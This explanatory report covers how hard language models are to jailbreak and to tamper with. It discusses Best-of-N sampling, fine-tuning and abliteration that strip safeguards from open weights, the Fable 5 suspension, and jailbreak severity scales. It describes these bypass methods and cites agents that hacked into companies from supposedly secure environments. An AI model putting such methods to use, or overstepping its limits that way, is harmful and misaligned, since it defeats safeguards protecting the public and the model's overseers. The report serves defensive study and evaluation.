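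More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097), which Davies takes as evidence that robustness comes from deliberate engineering. Results from the first agent competition also showed little consistent connection between capability and robustness.

The institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

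The gap between seven hours and 1,736 hours partly reflects a difference in what was counted. The institute reports how long a few specialists took to succeed. The bounty's total includes the time of everyone who tried and failed, while the one person who found a high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours. A successful attacker's time is the better guide to what a gifted individual could do, though it is biased towards the quickest or luckiest person. The total is more useful for estimating how often a crowd of mixed ability will break a system. Neither is a large obstacle to an organised group with months to work, but the delay gives a provider time to notice the failed attempts.

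### What a power law in attempts predicts

Effort can also mean the number of times an attacker repeats an automatic procedure. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Best-of-N attack, which samples replies to many random variations of a request. On the models of that time, the success rate after *N* samples roughly followed

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in *N* shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor.

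If an attack succeeds on 10% of requests after 100 samples and 30% after 1,000, the power law predicts 53% after 10,000 and 72% after 100,000. If every request instead had the same fixed chance of success per sample, the 10% at 100 samples would become 65% at 1,000 and nearly 100% at 10,000. Success rises much more slowly under the power law, but it keeps rising as samples are added. Hughes and colleagues used the power law to forecast success rates from a tenth of the samples, which would let a developer estimate the result of a large attack by running a much smaller one.

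The slow rise comes from averaging over requests of unequal difficulty. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* gives each request its own unknown chance of success, *θ*. If *θ* follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters *α* and *β*, then for large *N* the average share of requests that still fail is

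$$E\left[(1-\theta)^N\right] \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha}$$

where *Γ* is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent *α* depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero. If *α* is 0.3, ten times as many samples halve the share that still fails.

A forecast from this formula depends on the assumption about those hardest requests, and a small test provides little evidence about them. If 40% of the requests in the example could never succeed, the curve would never rise above 60%, and the forecast of 72% would be wrong no matter how well the line fitted the first thousand samples.

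In a finite test set, one request is the hardest to break. Once the attack has broken nearly all the others, the remaining failures shrink exponentially at the rate for that request. *Escaping Alignment* argues that this faster decline is consistent with the limited number of requests in the datasets, though some researchers had interpreted it as a change in the underlying law.

Mistakes by the judge can also produce a rising curve. When *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* repeated unchanged requests, a check for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, and a stricter grader gave 50%. Hughes and colleagues thought a more accurate classifier would help show how well the power law holds at large *N*.

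The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts and that the system stays the same, so it does not describe a human attacker or a provider that responds to attacks.

### What "nobody succeeded" depends on

Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants contributed a disproportionate share of the results, so whether one expert takes part could change a model's ranking. When a model enters also matters. OpenAI's o3 joined the first agent competition late, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it.

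Participants also work towards whatever earns money. In Anthropic's first bounty, an answer with half the detail of an unguarded model's earned the same as a complete one, so nobody had a financial reason to look for an attack that drew out more detail. Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. The nine reports with answers to more than six questions support his objection. "No universal jailbreak" was an accurate summary of the bounty but would be a poor one for someone worried about a particular question, since the easiest question was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in only four.

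Outsiders can check very little of this work. Gray Swan gave the full data from its late-2025 competition on hidden injections to British and American government institutes, but it published only 95 attacks, which worked on the open-weight model Qwen and did not transfer to any closed model. In the article that The Star carried, The New York Times withheld the name of one system that gave the institute's team instructions for a lethal mixture. This secrecy is sensible because publishing a working attack is dangerous, but readers have to trust the reported difficulty of an attack. They also cannot tell whether a jailbreak took longer because the model was stronger or because the team had not yet thought of the right approach.

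### How developers report testing in late 2026

OpenAI publishes its results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) separately evaluates static jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection. The October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers two cheaper models. Citing this card, a Chinese-language article by Bao Yilong (2026) reports that both models resisted adaptive multi-turn attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget tested.

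Bao also gives scores of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna on indirect prompt injection. OpenAI used its automated red-teaming method, GPT-Red, in both these tests and adversarial training. The models may therefore do better against GPT-Red than against a person who tries different attacks.

After that improvement, resistance to jailbreaks declined in the next release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports from OpenAI's November card that the company found the decline in both models and responded by changing which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz adds that this only partly fixed the problem. Resistance has to be measured again for every release, even when the same developer releases a new model a few weeks later.

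Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* is more informative about human effort because it reports hours, queries, refusals and the number of partial breaks. But the final system in that study guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic has since released stronger models such as Fable 5. A probe reads the internal activations of one model, so a new model needs a newly trained probe. The 1,736 hours of attacks on the old one are therefore little evidence of how well the new one will hold up.

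## Attackers who hold the weights

Filters, probes and account bans work only while the developer runs the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that once a developer publishes the weights, access rules no longer apply and the developer cannot restrict the inputs or outputs of a private copy.

Patches don't help much either, because a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall copies of the old one. As FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* notes, a jailbreak that works on a released version can therefore enable misuse of that version indefinitely.

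The only remaining safeguards are in the weights, which the attacker can change. The most common method is fine-tuning on chosen examples. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that runs many kinds of tampering attack, cites research in which a few harmful examples were enough to suppress refusals. Another method, abliteration, needs no training. The attacker finds the direction in the model's activations associated with refusal and removes it. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary in the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, discusses abliterated models as a route to terrorist misuse.

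Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, warns that well-meaning users can do this without current evaluations detecting it.

### Fine-tuning a model that stays closed

Customers who fine-tune a hosted model can change its behavior through training, but they have less control than attackers who hold the weights, because the provider still sees their training data and can withdraw the resulting model.

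Providers cannot reliably prevent fine-tuning attacks by inspecting the training data. *TamperBench* describes training sets that pass a provider's moderation and still produce harmful behaviour, for example by mixing a small share of harmful examples into ordinary ones. In February 2025, FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* reported that the strongest fine-tunable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were vulnerable to fine-tuning attacks, as was an open-weight DeepSeek model. Those models are now obsolete, but FAR.AI had also found that larger, more capable models could be more vulnerable to some of these attacks, so there was little reason to expect the problem to go away as models improved. The provider's main advantage is that it can stop an attack it notices.

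### What a tamper-resistant safeguard is for

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, define the aim. A developer releases weights *θ_G* that contain a safeguard *G*, and an attacker modifies them. The safeguard is tamper-resistant if

$$\text{safety}(\text{attack}(\theta_G))$$

stays high across a broad range of strong attacks. The model must also stay useful, because overwriting the weights with noise would satisfy the definition perfectly.

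The definition assumes an attacker with limited computing power. Someone who could afford a large fraction of the original training cost could train a model without safeguards, and no property of the released weights would stop them. A tamper-resistant safeguard is therefore meant to make removal expensive, ideally enough that stealing or building another model would be easier.

### TAR and its re-evaluation

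Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), applies adversarial training to tampering. The team started with Llama 3 8B and scrambled its internal representations of hazardous text. They then repeated a loop 750 times. In each round, simulated attackers fine-tuned the model for 64 steps, and the program adjusted the original weights so that such attacks would recover less. The objective is

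$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{TR}\, \mathbb{E}_{attack}\left[L_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{retain}\, L_{retain}(\theta)$$

The first term is large when the simulated attacks succeed, and the second is large when the model loses its ordinary abilities. The two *λ* values set the balance between them. One early choice of *L_TR* hindered the attacker only for the first few steps, after which the attack recovered, so the team replaced it with one that hindered the attacker throughout the simulated attack.

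They tested the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Guessing scores 25%. The table gives accuracy on the biosecurity version and includes two earlier methods for removing knowledge, RMU and LLMU, for comparison.

| Safeguard | Other subjects, before attack | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, average after 26 attacks |
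|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

All three methods hid the knowledge, but only TAR kept most of it hidden after fine-tuning. TAR also lowered scores on other subjects by 12.6 percentage points, a large loss for a commercial model. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training.

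*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) re-tested TAR and a similar defence called RepNoise. RepNoise's designers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after an attacker fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the order of the training examples and ran the attack five times at each learning rate (the size of the training steps). At two of the learning rates, the most successful run produced almost the same harmfulness score as the original Llama 2 model without the defence.

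TAR had the same weakness, and changing the random seed alone could make it fail. Other small changes also made the defences much less effective, including a different implementation of the training program, slightly different fine-tuning settings and a new prompt template for the test questions. The template result casts particular doubt on claims that a defence removes knowledge. Changing the template does not train the model, so any knowledge it brings out must still have been in the weights.

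Defenders need to test many fine-tuning configurations, run each one repeatedly, and report the worst result as well as the average. TAR's paper reported averages over attacks and over three repeats of each, but a real attacker keeps the best run and discards the rest. If one run in three removes a safeguard, an attacker who makes five independent runs has about an 87% chance of removing it.

Qi and colleagues also ask developers to state exactly what a safeguard should withstand. They compare this to the rating of household safes, where TL-15 means that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A narrow claim still needs thorough testing, because Qi and colleagues broke both defences while staying within each paper's own threat model.

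The TAR paper has since reduced its claims. Qi and colleagues quote it as claiming resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while a later version, which cites their re-evaluation, claims resistance to hundreds. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still make attacks harder in some cases.

### *Deep Ignorance*: leaving the knowledge out

TAR and RepNoise are designed to suppress knowledge that a model already has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed hazardous biology from the pretraining data to try to prevent the model from learning it.

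The filter has two stages. The first selects documents that contain at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, and a small classifier then determines which of these to remove. Most documents never reach the classifier, so the filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document selected by the keywords, or 8.42% of the main dataset. In the final phase of training, adding the classifier roughly halved the share of documents removed, from 9.36% to 4.96%, so many of the documents that a keyword filter removes are probably harmless.

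The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design and amount of training, so the researchers could attribute differences between them to the filtering with unusual confidence.

A model could score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version. On multiple choice they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but Circuit Breakers reduced scores slightly more. The team found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

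The filtered models stood out much more in the tampering tests, in which the researchers fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, over some 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, outperforming the best defences added after pretraining by more than a factor of ten.

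Even harmless fine-tuning, on Wikipedia articles that were not about biological threats, quickly made Circuit Breakers stop working. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores.

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier tests, but not for a determined attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors and used about 0.06% as much text as the model's original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They suggest that the main obstacle may instead be getting good training text, since creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 and more dangerous material should be harder to assemble. This is plausible, but they did not measure how an attack's success depends on the effort put into its data.

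### When the information is in the prompt

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked the models each question with and without the relevant abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore find and use some of the missing knowledge.

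Adding Circuit Breakers to the filtered models made them fail these questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But no defence in the study, including this combination, withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right document could also read it without a model's help. This is a good reply when the attacker needs a single fact, but a weaker one when the attacker needs a model to combine and explain many documents. With a closed model, a provider could use the same property to keep hazardous knowledge out of the weights and supply it from a separate database only to trusted users.

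Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data, and some of the resulting models were easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of those studies and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They suspect that a model needs precise information to explain a laboratory technique, but not to be rude or try to help a criminal. If so, filtering might help prevent the use of models for bioweapons but do little to prevent their use for harassment.

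The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, could not act as chatbots or agents, and were less capable than other open models of their size. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and close variants. It is the best published so far for a durable safeguard in open weights, but it does not show that a frontier model would be equally resistant.

### Cheaper ways to tamper

Several papers from 2026 dispute the practice of measuring tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that this measure is incomplete because someone running their own copy of a model can manipulate the prompt or the model's internal representations with much less effort than fine-tuning takes. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* makes a similar criticism of defences built to withstand fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* examines why such defences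 weaken when an attacker keeps training the model.

This criticism applies less to *Deep Ignorance* than to TAR, because *Deep Ignorance* tested several attacks that need less compute. The filtered models mostly withstood them, although attacks on the models' internal representations were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions. The team suspected that these attacks had helped the models guess better, since the same attacks failed on the harder version of the test.

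*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) introduces a defence against abliteration that takes about two minutes to apply on one graphics processor and doesn't require retraining the model. Anyone who distributes a model could add it. But an attacker can ignore the protected copy if an unprotected one is already online, so the defence is most useful when the original developer applies it before release.

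### Tampering as a test of closed models

Tampering is also useful for evaluating models whose weights stay private, an argument O'Brien and colleagues credit to Che and colleagues (2025), among others. When every jailbreak fails, testers can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or the jailbreaks failed to elicit it. A developer has the weights, so it can also fine-tune the model or alter its activations. If the ability then appears, the model may have had it all along. If many different kinds of tampering fail to produce it, that is strong evidence that the model doesn't have it.

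In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, filtering and Circuit Breakers looked about equally good against ordinary questions and text attacks. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia then restored the knowledge that Circuit Breakers had suppressed, which a test limited to prompts would not have revealed.

Fine-tuning a model on dangerous text to test whether it still has dangerous knowledge can also teach it that knowledge. One way to check for this is to run the same fine-tuning on a second model that has never seen the material. If the model under test recovers the knowledge in 50 steps and the second model needs thousands, the first almost certainly had it already.

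A model that fails a tampering test may still be safe to offer as a closed service, since ordinary users cannot alter its weights. But the developer would then have to argue that its safeguards will hold, rather than that the model is incapable of the harm. Arguing incapability is attractive because it would also cover jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, and perhaps theft of the weights. A failed tampering attack does not prove incapability, however, because the attack, like a jailbreak, may have been too weak.

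### Text attacks on DeepSeek and Kimi

Many attackers will not need to tamper with an open model. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, through the developer's official API. The model refused every harmful request when the testers asked plainly, but three attacks that required little skill succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain tested, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

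| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| Second attack | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Third attack | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so these attacks carried almost no jailbreak tax.

FAR.AI got a similar result for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (November 2026), the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and up to 99.4% under one fixed text attack.

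Both tests left the weights unchanged, so they do not measure tamper resistance. They show that the safeguards were weak even against someone who could only send text. Fixing that weakness would be worthwhile, but it would not stop an attacker who can retrain the model.

### Whether the protection can be in the weights

Tamirisa and colleagues present TAR as evidence that progress on tamper resistance is possible, and *Deep Ignorance* has since provided much better evidence. *Beyond the Binary* calls for more investment in safety measures built into the weights and into how developers distribute them, but acknowledges doubts about whether methods for removing knowledge can work at scale and withstand retraining.

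The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* is more pessimistic. It acknowledges that safeguards are improving but calls the barriers to removing them "frighteningly low". It mainly argues that attackers can use AI too. If a model can do the engineering needed to remove a safeguard, tamper resistance largely just makes that work more expensive. This is a serious problem for defences that rely on attackers lacking skill. It is less of a problem for data filtering if the dangerous text itself is scarce, but a capable model might help to gather that too.

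O'Brien and colleagues see filtering as one layer of protection, and say that managing the risks of open models may also require monitoring and other measures outside the model. Their results make it hard to argue for relying only on safeguards built into the weights.

Moonshot has tried another approach, limiting what the released model can do. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. The company's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability. This could reduce the harm from a jailbreak even with a compliance rate of 99.4%, because the model would have little dangerous help to give.

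It is unclear how closely this resembles *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so removing data from the later training would not erase what Kimi K3 had already learned. A joint American and British government evaluation, published by NIST, found that Kimi K3 performed well below the leading models at hacking. On average it completed 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The evaluation also found that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. Cyber skills are also likely to be harder to isolate than facts about biological viruses, because finding a flaw in a program and fixing it require much of the same knowledge.

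Keeping the weights private makes filters and bans possible, but does not guarantee that they work well. Two of the four closed models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* were cheap to break.

Before releasing weights, a developer should test the model with its safeguards removed, because some people will use it that way. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* provides software for such tests. In 2025 it found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were evaluating these risks comprehensively. If the model would give serious help with a weapon once its safeguards are removed, present safeguards are too weak to justify releasing it, and the developer cannot undo the release.

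## Incidents in deployed systems and how severity is rated

When a developer tests its own model, it chooses the attackers, the harmful requests and the grader. In a real incident, attackers choose their own goals and methods and face whatever safeguards the developer has deployed. Incidents can therefore expose weaknesses that nobody thought to test for, and they can do real harm.

Incidents are also limited as evidence. Nobody knows how many attempts failed or escaped notice, so incident counts cannot be converted into rates. There is no control group, so investigators may establish that a thief used a chatbot, but not what the thief would have managed without one. Developers choose which cases to publish, and some findings circulate only among companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes how the industry body's members can share jailbreaks and other weaknesses with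 one another.

Some AI incidents occur without anyone trying to make the model misbehave. For example, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Such cases provide little evidence about how well models resist attack.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The best-documented dispute over a jailbreak began with a report from researchers rather than a crime. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report.

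At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

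The government published little of its reasoning. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* (2026), which drew on Reuters, officials believed that a jailbreak could let adversaries use the models to find vulnerabilities. In a later post quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He reportedly wrote in a letter that the company had agreed to look for security risks, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity.

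Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak had revealed nothing that older and weaker models could not also do. It tested such models on the same material, and several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

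### Whether there was a bypass

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, reviewed the report unpaid at Anthropic's request. In an Atlantic article excerpted by Willison (2026), she explained that the testers gave Fable 5 deliberately insecure code. The model refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code", and the testers then took further steps by hand. She called this "the model working as intended".

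That view is reasonable, since programmers need to fix insecure code. Still, the model refused one wording of the request and then gave much the same information in response to another. Many jailbreaks work this way. Whether this case counts as a bypass depends on what the safeguard was for.

Anthropic answered that question in more detail after the redeployment, when Anthropic published the categories that Fable 5's cybersecurity filters use:

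| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block until the company can confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing simple or known flaws | Allow |

Under this policy, fixing the code was benign and finding its flaws was low-risk, but developing an exploit is high-risk. Anthropic described the whole episode as routine defensive work, yet it also wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By the company's own later policy, its filters probably should have blocked the exploit, although any of the other models could have supplied it.

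The comparison with weaker models is also incomplete, because both strong and weak models can find easy flaws, and deliberately insecure code may contain mostly easy ones. A more informative test would have used the same prompts on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos 5, but it did not describe such a test. If officials feared that a small bypass would lead to a larger one, the published comparison did not fully address that concern.

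Anthropic responded with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The service sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so the filter does little to stop anyone from finding those vulnerabilities. The filter could be useful on harder code, where Fable 5's extra ability matters.

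According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The old safeguards were in place when the government ordered the suspension. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's tests in July found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

That June, a separate dispute was more plainly about whether a bypass had occurred. A well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have used several agents to get harmful cybersecurity and chemistry content from Fable 5. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports Anthropic's reply that the posted examples did not prove a real jailbreak. Outsiders could not settle this from screenshots, because they would have to know whether the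 answers were correct and what the filters should have blocked.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government were arguing without an agreed measure of severity. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how serious they are, set their own timetable for fixes and do not promise to act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered researchers a concrete way to report a jailbreak. In August the White House announced its own framework for evaluating advanced models, but Hiscott and colleagues report that it decided not to publish the framework.

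In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Its three criteria are how much capability the attacker gains, how wide the jailbreak's scope is, and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The Forum's members already set capability thresholds at which a model needs extra safeguards (Frontier Model Forum, 2026, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*). The severity rating complements these thresholds because it applies later, when someone has got past the safeguards and the developer must decide how urgently to respond.

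The Forum's criteria closely resemble those in an early draft that Anthropic published in July, after discussions with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Forum may combine its criteria differently, but the draft shows how a scale of this kind can work. It covers cybersecurity only and scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker AI models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or major help to experts, with severe consequences if misused.
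- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or tasks on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it.

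### Two invented jailbreaks

Suppose a researcher spends months on a technique that makes a model reveal a previously unknown, critical flaw in the software of a widely used router. The technique works only for that flaw and takes many attempts, and the researcher tells only the developer. Now suppose someone posts a sentence online that makes the same model look for flaws in any program, but the model finds only what free scanners already find.

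| Axis | Router jailbreak | Scanner jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low | High |
| Discoverability | 0 | Full marks |
| Result | Low total, which assessors should raise | CJS-0 |

The scanner jailbreak gets the lowest rating because it gives an attacker nothing new, even though it is broad, easy and public. The sum alone would underrate the router jailbreak, but the draft lets assessors raise the level for a novel critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, even if the technique is narrow. They could judge the router jailbreak to be high or critical.

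In less extreme cases, adding the scores can rank a dangerous but narrow jailbreak below one that offers only a slight gain. If every axis ran from 0 to 4, the router jailbreak might total 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5, while a jailbreak that scored 1 for gain and 4 on every other axis would total 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. The drafters appear to have anticipated this, since their first example of a reason to raise a score fits the router case exactly. But the ratings of the most dangerous narrow jailbreaks then depend on discretion, which a common scale should reduce.

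A scale with other priorities can reverse the ranking. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that this bug bounty programme uses:

$$\text{score} = 10 \times (0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.3\,RT + 0.3\,FD)$$

*BV* and *BM* reflect how many vendors and models the jailbreak affects, *RT* how well it carries over to other subjects, and *FD* how dangerous the output is. If the scanner jailbreak works everywhere, so that it rates 1 on the first three, and its output rates 0.2, it scores 7.6. If the router jailbreak rates 0.1 for vendors, 0.1 for models, 0 for other subjects and 1 for its output, it scores 3.4. A bounty programme has good reason to reward techniques that work on many models, but an official deciding whether to suspend a model should not use that score.

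### How this differs from CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw (for example, whether the attack works over a network or requires a password) and how much damage it would do to the affected system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) works fairly well for some prompt injections. In 2025, researchers found that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. The flaw, EchoLeak, received a CVSS score of 9.3 because the attacker could read data without authorisation. Jailbreaks are harder to score because the user has permission to use the model, the service keeps running, data need not leak, and the harm comes later, to someone else.

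The jailbreak scale therefore measures how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, which changes as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been severe. The same output today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. Log4Shell's CVSS base score has remained 10 since 2021 because it depends only on the flaw, not on what other tools attackers have.

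A moving baseline suits decisions about a single model, but it can hide a weakness that several models share. If two companies released equally capable models with the same weakness, each could claim that a jailbreak of its own model added nothing to what attackers could already do with the other's. As poorly guarded models become more capable, the measured severity of jailbreaks in other models will fall, even if attackers can do more damage than before.

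Anthropic also had a stake in where the baseline lay. The Amazon finding would very probably rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's own draft scale, because weaker models reproduced all of it. Measuring severity by what an attacker gains is still sensible, but a company should not be the only one to score jailbreaks of its own models.

Security teams rarely rely on CVSS alone, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares jailbreak scoring with two systems that supplement CVSS. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses records of past exploitation to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a series of questions that an organisation answers to reach a decision, such as whether to fix a flaw immediately. A counterpart to SSVC would be easy to write for jailbreaks, but a counterpart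 to EPSS would need a large record of which jailbreaks criminals go on to use, and no such public record exists.

### What real misuse looks like

Developers' misuse reports come closest to such a record. Those from 2025 suggest that people who misuse models often don't need an elaborate jailbreak. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), Google's threat intelligence group described a handful of failed attempts to jailbreak Gemini by pasting in publicly available jailbreaks with small changes. Government-backed groups mostly used Gemini for tasks it would do for any user, such as research, debugging and translation.

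Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described North Korean workers who used Claude to obtain and keep remote programming jobs under false identities. Nothing in a request to improve a job application or fix a program would lead a filter to block it, because the fraud depended on who was asking.

Other attackers met refusals and got around them by hiding their purpose. OpenAI's October 2025 report on malicious uses described Russian-speaking criminals who asked ChatGPT directly for malware and were refused. They asked instead for pieces of code that were harmless individually and probably assembled them elsewhere. A month later, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. The group told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the operation into innocent-looking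 tasks.

Anthropic called that a jailbreak. The Fable 5 testers had also replaced a forbidden request with an ordinary one, but Anthropic and Moussouris considered the result normal defensive work. The two cases differ in what the person does with the answer, so the wording of the request cannot distinguish them.

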